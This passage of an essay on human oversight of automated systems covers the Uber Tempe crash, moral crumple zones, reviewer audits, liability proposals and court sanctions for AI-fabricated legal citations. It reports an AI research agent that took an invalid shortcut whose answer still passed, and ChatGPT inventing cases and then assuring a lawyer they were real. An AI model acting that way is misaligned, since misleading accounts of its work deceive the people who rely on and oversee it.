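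But few people appeal. In one document Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would challenge a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether or not they were correct. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but an organisation that relied on them to measure its error rate would miss most of its errors.

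Green's proposal has drawbacks. A trial takes time, and officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes. An agency that abandons a tool because its oversight failed a test may return to a process that nobody has tested. A fair trial would therefore compare officials using the tool, officials working without it, and the tool alone.

### How to tell whether a review is real

The time a reviewer spends on a case can show that they didn't read it, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Longer times prove less, because the reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. If a manager sets a four-minute minimum, reviewers may just wait four minutes. Averages can also mislead, because an average of one minute per case could mean that a reviewer spends ten minutes on every tenth case and approves the rest unread.

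The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is also easy to collect. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is suspicious if the system is known to make mistakes. But, as with the rising approval of AI-written code on GitHub, nobody can tell what the right rate is without knowing how often the system is wrong. Setting a target rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

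Suppose again that a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that three reviewers each handle the whole set.

| Reviewer (illustrative) | Outputs overridden | Overrides that were correct | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: finds 40 errors but also rejects 10 sound outputs | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Random: rejects every twentieth output unread | 50 | about 5% | 47 or 48 |
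| Timid: rejects only the 10 most obvious errors | 10 | 100% | 40 |

The careful and random reviewers have the same override rate. An audit of overrides would quickly tell them apart, but it would make the timid reviewer look best, because all of that reviewer's objections were right. Organisations tend to examine disagreements because these stand out in the log and may draw complaints, but the 40 errors that the timid reviewer let through are among the agreements.

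An auditor therefore has to recheck a random sample of approved outputs as well. In a sample of 100 outputs approved by each reviewer, the auditor would find on average about one error from the careful reviewer and four from the timid one. About a third of the time, the careful reviewer's sample would contain no errors, and a manager might wrongly conclude that nothing gets through. The auditor needs larger samples, or several months of them, to estimate a catch rate with any confidence.

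Auditors should also decide each case before seeing the system's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, because automation bias affects auditors too. They also need better evidence than the reviewer had. An auditor who rechecked van Terheyden's claim using only the diagnosis code and Cigna's coverage policy might well have recorded the denial as correct.

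## The Uber test-car death and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's software and employed Rafaela Vasquez as a safety operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over if the software failed. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. Prosecutors later charged her but not Uber.

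The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the crash, drawing on the car's logs, camera footage and phone records. It shows what the software did in the last few seconds and how long an attentive operator would have had to respond.

### The operator's job

Uber required its operators to monitor the road and the software, and to take control in an emergency. They had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

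Uber's three-week training course included drills with motorised pedestrian dummies. Vasquez had since completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving. Operators could work for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, whereas European airport screeners must stop or change tasks after 20 minutes. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg.

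### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
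| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second hold on braking | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

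The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The hold applied when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave the operator no signal that the hold had begun. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after one second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. An operator who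 relied on the alert in Tempe would have had a fifth of a second to respond.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

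Uber had also removed the second operator, who until autumn 2017 sat in the passenger seat of each test car and logged events on a laptop. Uber gave the logging to the driver because a new tablet made it simpler and one-person crews let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second operator had a much looser role than an airline's pilot monitoring, but could still have noticed a hazard or a colleague looking at a phone.

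Uber knew that some operators used their phones. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, and between April 2017 and February 2018 its managers found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem, so they may have missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

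### What an attentive operator could have done

Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on her work phone.

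The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. But the car was still finishing a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might not have seen her that early.

This estimate assumes the operator was attentive when Herzberg appeared. It does not show that a person could stay that attentive for a whole shift, and the NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

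### The Board's findings and the legal outcomes

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

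The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame, so its finding of "probable cause" is not a legal verdict. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in an added statement that Uber as well as Vasquez had shown automation complacency, since the company had dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no reasons in the letter, so it is unclear from it whether Polk thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that its failings were not criminal.

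The case then went back to the local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

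### Elish's concept

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over it. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

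Elish writes more about how the public assigns blame than about legal liability. Days after the Tempe crash, long before the NTSB published its analysis of the software, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges.

#### Three Mile Island

Elish's earliest case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Backup pipes could not replace the water because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

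The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Their decision made the accident much worse, but misleading instruments led them to it. They had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full.

Early headlines blamed human error, and news reports mostly used the term to mean the operators' errors, leaving out those of managers and designers. Elish points out that managers had known about the pipe problem for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that other people had designed the control room.

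#### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the pilots pulled it up.

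The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to recognise. At one point the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. The two control sticks also moved independently, and for a time one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, without either realising it.

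French investigators cited the sensors, the aircraft's feedback, the pilots' training and the crew's response. Elish found that American news reports focused on the crew, and that CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model. She also blames the way regulators certify autopilots, which is to assess the autopilot as a piece of equipment and pass it if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

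Elish accepts that the pilots of Air France 447 had enough time and information to recover. They had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were working from wrong information. This makes the crash a weaker example of a moral crumple zone, although automation had left two of the pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

### What counts against the label

A case is not a moral crumple zone if the blame falls on the people who had control. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. Patients sued the manufacturer and newspapers blamed the computer, rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing about the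 fault. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The label also fits badly if the person who takes the blame could realistically have prevented the failure, which counts against applying it to Vasquez. She could brake at any time, she knew that Uber banned phones, and an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The vigilance decrement also cannot fully explain what she did. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not had time to tire of monitoring the road. Complacency built up over 73 earlier trips is a more plausible explanation.

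Other facts support calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone. Uber, not Vasquez, wrote the software that kept losing track of Herzberg, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator. The NTSB found that Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and the state of Arizona all contributed to the crash, but only Vasquez was convicted over it. She deserved some blame for her own conduct, but the criminal case also put some of Uber's blame on her.

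### Invented books and the conditions for oversight

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. It attributed the invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. He took the blame, saying he usually checked such material but hadn't this time. King Features, which said it banned AI-generated content, stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement.

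In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an AI agent effectively only if they know the system well enough, can sufficiently observe what it does, have meaningful control over it, and can intervene in time. People who lack these conditions risk becoming moral crumple zones. Passi and Singh are writing about agents, but the same conditions can be used to judge how much responsibility Vasquez and the writer should bear.

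| Condition | Vasquez | The freelance writer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Had training in the software's limits | Usually checked AI material, so knew it could be wrong |
| Observation | Had a clear view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Could see every title |
| Control | Could brake or steer, but had no say over the Volvo's braking system | Chose the tool and could remove any book |
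| Timely intervention | Had two to four seconds, if attentive | Had until the deadline |

The writer met all four conditions. He could have looked up the 15 titles in a library catalogue in half an hour, at two minutes each. He is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone, even though he lost work over the list. But King Features and the newspapers could have checked the titles just as easily, and their editors had the authority to stop publication. Their failure does not excuse his, though it means he should not bear all the blame.

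Users of AI agents can be in a much weaker position. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those results. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work. A scientist who checked only the final numbers would have approved an invalid analysis.

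Reviewing an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read them, and would still have to work out which messages mattered. Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts while neglecting knowledge and observation, which reviewers need in order to tell when to pause the agents.

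The evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and from interviews, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. The four conditions also don't specify how much knowledge is "adequate" or how much observation is "sufficient". An employer could claim to meet them all by giving staff a short course and access to a log they have no time to read.

### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

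It is fair to blame reviewers who have the time, skill and authority to check properly but do not, and the prospect of blame probably makes others more careful. A writer who knows that the publisher will bear all the consequences has less reason to spend half an hour checking sources in a library catalogue. Courts have applied similar reasoning when sanctioning individual lawyers for filing fabricated citations. "Moral crumple zone" can also become an excuse, since almost everyone who uses a complex system lacks control over some part of it.

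The usual reply is that employers set the workload and choose the tools. If the writer had to check 50 such lists a day, the half-hour checks would take 25 hours. Threatening to punish him would not give him more time, and might encourage him to hide skipped checks. The employer could reduce the load, hire another checker or stop using the tool. Uber had similar options, none of which Vasquez could have carried out herself. After the crash, it restored the second operator, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

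This reply is convincing when an impossible workload or a bad tool caused the miss. It is weaker when the reviewer skipped a quick, easy check, as the freelance writer did. A company's share of the blame also does not have to reduce the reviewer's. Prosecutors could have regarded Vasquez's phone use as a crime and still thought Uber's testing programme reckless. Blaming an individual is most harmful when it ends the inquiry, because the employer can then replace the reviewer and leave the next one working under the same conditions.

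### Proposals to move the liability

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, Htin argues that a law requiring people to do something they cannot reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Htin wants courts to expect more of AI developers and of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

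The argument starts from the Learned Hand formula, which some American courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking the reading list would have cost $25 of the writer's time, that there was a 20% chance of an invented title, and that publishing one would cause $10,000 of harm. The expected loss is $2,000, so skipping the check was negligent. Htin contrasts this with an AI tool that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. A doctor cannot verify its finding by looking at the scan, however long they spend on it, so B is effectively infinite and the formula does not find the doctor negligent.

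Htin would therefore make deployers responsible for designing a job that a person can do. Deployers would have to train staff to recognise the system's failures, show staff when the system is uncertain, and sometimes slow it down. For example, a judge might have to record reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor systems in use and report serious failures.

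Some scholars would go further and make developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Htin objects that this could discourage innovation and make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse.

Htin's protection for developers that follow a standard has its own weakness, because a company can complete all the required documents without finding out whether anyone using its system can catch an error. Green's proposal that agencies should prove their oversight works before using an algorithm addresses this problem more directly.

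Courts could also use measured catch rates to judge whether a person could feasibly have done the check. Suppose an employer planted similar errors in material being reviewed by competent people with the same tools and workload as the person on trial. One more miss would be weak evidence of carelessness if those reviewers missed 60% of the errors, and much stronger evidence if they missed 2%. The test would have to cover a normal shift, because people may perform much better in a short test when they know someone is watching.

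Moving liability to deployers would not help everyone who takes the blame for AI errors. In common-law countries, employers are already generally liable to victims for their employees' negligence at work, but usually not for the negligence of independent contractors. The freelance writer chose his own AI tool and was supposed to check its output, so he was arguably the deployer as well as the reviewer. A rule that made deployers liable could leave him just as liable, unless it also required the companies that bought and published his work to check it.

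## Mata v. Avianca and later sanctions for fabricated citations

A lawyer can look up a court case about as easily as the freelance writer could have looked up a book. In American courts, a lawyer who signs a document also promises the judge that they made reasonable inquiries before filing it. In 2023 two New York lawyers broke that promise by filing fabricated citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up.

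### How ChatGPT's cases reached a judge

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

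According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order of 22 June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the reply to Avianca. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed and filed it. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not open any of the cases it cited. He signed below a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the contents were true.

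The firm mostly worked in state courts. It had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, two large legal databases, and its subscription to a third, Fastcase, gave it limited access to federal cases. Schwartz tried Fastcase, then turned to ChatGPT. He had heard about it from his family and the press and thought it was a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it answered without citing any cases. When he then asked for cases that supported the argument, and later typed "show me more cases", the chatbot "complied by making them up", Castel wrote.

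ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts but never a full decision. He looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before first citing the case or only before sending the court an excerpt. He mentioned no doubts in either filing.

The lawyers had several chances to discover or admit the problem.

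| Date in 2023 | Opportunity | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca has the document to sign | Checks the style and files it |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers name seven cases they cannot find | LoDuca forwards their reply unread; Schwartz reads it and assumes the cases are hard to find |
| 11–12 April | The judge orders copies of nine decisions | LoDuca asks for more time, falsely saying he is on holiday |
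| 25 April | The copies are due | They file copies or excerpts of eight and say they cannot find the ninth |
| 4 May | The judge orders LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions | Schwartz admits on 25 May that ChatGPT produced fake cases |

Even a quick look at the excerpts might have exposed them as fabricated. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death, then turns into a claim by another man whose airline had overbooked his flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had prepared the April affidavit and taken it to LoDuca, who signed it, apparently without asking any questions.

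Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he presented this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be wrong. The judge treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. ChatGPT could not verify its own cases, but a person could have checked them in the databases it named.

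Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. Avianca had not asked them to pay its legal costs. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April.

Fabricated citations can also reappear by accident. The lawyers hired separate counsel for the sanctions hearing, and the first version of that counsel's brief listed three of the fake cases among its authorities. Counsel quickly noticed and corrected the mistake.

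### What a signature certifies

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves in federal civil cases. When they sign, file, submit or later argue from a document, they certify that its legal arguments rest on existing law, which does not include invented opinions, or on a serious case for changing that law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

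The words "later advocating," added in 1993, extend the duty beyond the day of filing. A lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again, so the warnings in March and April mattered a great deal in *Mata*.

If the other side asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A judge can also consider sanctions without a request, as happened in *Mata*, but federal courts in New York then require proof of bad faith. Sloppy research alone would not have met that standard. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without making any inquiry, and Schwartz by ignoring strong signs that two of the cases did not exist.

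Rule 11 gives good answers to some of the seven questions about a review duty. It identifies who is responsible, and it makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. But it does not specify what evidence reviewers must consult, how long they should spend or what record they should keep.

In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a federal judge in Oklahoma was more specific, requiring a person to confirm every cited authority in recognised primary legal sources, independently of any automated tool. The judge wrote that the signature "certifies human diligence, not mechanical output". The New York judge Linda Kevins quoted the verification requirement in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026). Some judges have gone further and issued their own orders on certifying the use of AI.

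### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began compiling cases of fabricated citations in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. His list is now the usual source for the number of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 by late November 2026.

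Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts court decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes mere allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes at his discretion. Most entries concern fake citations, but the database also covers other invented content, such as false legal arguments. It does not attempt to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

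Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor's analysis of the downloadable data, counted 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the American cases, or 39%. A separate British list, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

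American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). But the worldwide figures for all litigants fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert gives 117 for the fourth quarter so far.

That last figure will almost certainly rise. The quarter still had more than five weeks to run, and some decisions take time to reach the database. Between 10 October and late November the total grew by 150, more than the 117 cases recorded for the quarter, so some additions must have been older decisions. Decisions also lag behind filings. A Delaware lawyer who filed a faulty brief in January 2026 did not receive his penalty until November.

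#### Why the total is not an error rate

To find how often court filings contain fabricated citations, a researcher would need to know how many filings there were and how many fabrications nobody noticed. The database contains neither number. Roughly, the number of cases it records in a year is

cases recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × share of those that a court identifies in a decision Charlotin finds

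The total can therefore rise while lawyers are becoming more careful.

| Illustrative year | AI-assisted filings | Filings with a fabrication | Share identified and recorded | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 20% | 200 |
| Second | 300,000 | 1,500 (0.5%) | 40% | 600 |

In this example, the error rate halves while the number of recorded cases triples. That number could also fall without any improvement in the filings if judges grew tired of writing about fake citations and ignored them.

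Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Robert reports that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are easier to obtain. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because its court records are hard to access.

### Dividing responsibility among lawyers

Several lawyers may put their names on one filing. One drafts it, a partner supervises, and local counsel (a lawyer admitted to that court) may file it for a colleague from elsewhere. Judges usually hold that each person who signed had a duty to check the filing, then set penalties according to what each one did.

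| Case | Heaviest penalty | Others |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Drafter: $3,000 | $1,000 each for another signer and the lawyer who sponsored the drafter's admission |
| *Mattox* (Oklahoma, 2025) | Two firms: $23,423.90 between them in legal fees | $3,000 fine for the drafter; $2,000 for a referring lawyer who neither drafted nor signed; $1,000 fine for counsel of record and managing partner |
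| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Three lawyers: reprimand, removal from the case and referral for discipline | Two who had not done the drafting released |
| Lexos patent case (Kansas, 2026) | Lawyer who took responsibility: $5,000 | $3,000 each for two others; one released from further sanctions |
| *Cassata* (New York, 2026) | Firm: $8,000 towards the other side's legal fees | $1,000 each for the drafter and her supervisor |

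The first three rows come from a chart that Kevins attached to her decision. In the Kansas case, the federal district court found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing documents with fabricated or misrepresented authority. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) lists the fines and adds that the judge revoked the lead lawyer's admission to the court. She also required one of the others to file a certificate describing his firm's new procedures.

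Five signatures on a filing provide no more protection than one if each lawyer assumes that another has looked up the cited cases. Fining only the drafter would leave the other four with little reason to ask whether anyone had. But if all five must look up every citation, the client may pay for the same work five times. A firm could instead assign the check to one named person, who would record the source used for each case, and have the other signers look at that record before they sign.

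#### Supervisors

*Cassata* was a dispute over a house that collapsed during building work. A lawyer admitted to the bar about a year earlier, whose firm represented the architect, filed a brief with two non-existent cases, an invented quotation, and two real cases that did not support her points. Her supervisor had little idea how the firm's research software worked.

She denied using AI and said she had copied from another lawyer's brief that she found on Westlaw, without checking it. A judge had already criticised that brief for citing non-existent cases. Kevins did not believe that the new brief was prepared without AI, but held that it made no difference, because the lawyer had to check the citations wherever she found them.

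The firm's handbook had rules on AI, but they did not cover copying from a brief that someone else might have written with AI. The supervisor conceded that this could be a gap. The firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw, and he told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". The judge concluded that the supervisor could not properly oversee a junior lawyer's use of a tool he did not understand.

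He also helped revise the letter that the junior lawyer sent to the court after the other side complained. The letter apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that any cases were non-existent. The firm therefore failed both to catch the errors and to correct them candidly.

A requirement that someone open every cited case would cover copied briefs like this one, which a rule limited to AI-generated text would miss. The supervisor could enforce this requirement without knowing how the AI tool works.

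#### Local counsel

Judges have treated local counsel less consistently. In Wyoming, the sponsoring lawyer paid $1,000. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described how a New York firm hired a local lawyer about two weeks before an important deadline. Both he and the lead lawyer filed memoranda with false citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

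In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Courts can reasonably consider how much time a reviewer had, but local counsel can refuse to file a document they have not checked, or ask the court for more time. If judges routinely excused late checks, lead lawyers would have less reason to send their drafts early. Sparing someone who accepted responsibility also encourages candour, so the Delaware decision can be defended even though it weakens the local lawyer's incentive to check.

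#### Clients, assistants and opponents

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee revised a brief with an AI search tool while leading the firm's pilot of it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. As the signer, he remained responsible for the brief even though he had delegated the checking. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the penalty fell on the person with the most control.

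Some lawyers outsource their drafting. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, a 2025 New Mexico case in Kevins's chart, a lawyer paid a company to write a brief, then signed it without checking it. The judge fined him $1,500 and ordered him to report the drafter to disciplinary authorities.

Fabricated citations can also harm clients. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. Evidence suggested that one of the clients had helped produce them. The Washington State Bar Association article *Parade of Horribles* reports that the judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. He also ordered payment of the defendants' legal fees and fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using a formula from an Oregon appeals court. The fine matches $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation.

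Such a formula makes fines predictable, but it bases them on the size of the error rather than the effort needed to prevent it. A lawyer who skipped the check once could face a small or large fine, depending on how many cases the software happened to fabricate.

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice their opponents' fake citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined one lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's fees. According to the ABA Journal, the court explained that the other side had not told it about the fake citations and seemed to learn of them only from the court. This gives opponents a financial reason to check citations, although a filing lawyer who relied on them to do so would be shifting that work to someone else.

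### The missing check

Nobody on the filing side opened all the cited cases in an independent source before submitting these documents. Schwartz's citation for *Varghese* was "925 F.3d 1339", meaning page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. That page belongs to a real case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Anyone who had looked up the citation would have seen that the case names didn't match.

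Avianca's lawyers and the judge had no special expertise in AI, but they searched for the cited cases and could not find several of them. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking AI output against court records, so cost is no longer much of an excuse for not checking. Software can also do the checking, provided it uses those records instead of relying on the model that wrote the brief.

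Some lawyers seem not to have thought that their job included reading the cases they cited. In *Mezu v. Mezu*, a Maryland appeal in Kevins's chart, a lawyer left the drafting and checking to a clerk who was not a lawyer and did not realise that the tools involved AI. The lawyer admitted that he did not normally read the cases he cited. AI made this habit more dangerous, because a human assistant might misremember a page number but would rarely invent an entire decision.

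#### When the case is real

A real case may not support the point it is cited for. Schwartz told the court that he had authenticated two of ChatGPT's cases in Fastcase. But Castel found that only one of the real authorities in the filing, and part of another, supported the filing's points. The fake *Varghese* opinion also miscited real decisions.

| Question | How to check | Example from *Varghese* |
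|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation and compare the names | "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." does not exist; another case has that citation |
| Does it contain the quotation? | Search the full text | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is real but lacks the quoted words |
| Does it support the point? | Read the decision | *Begier v. IRS* is real but does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue |

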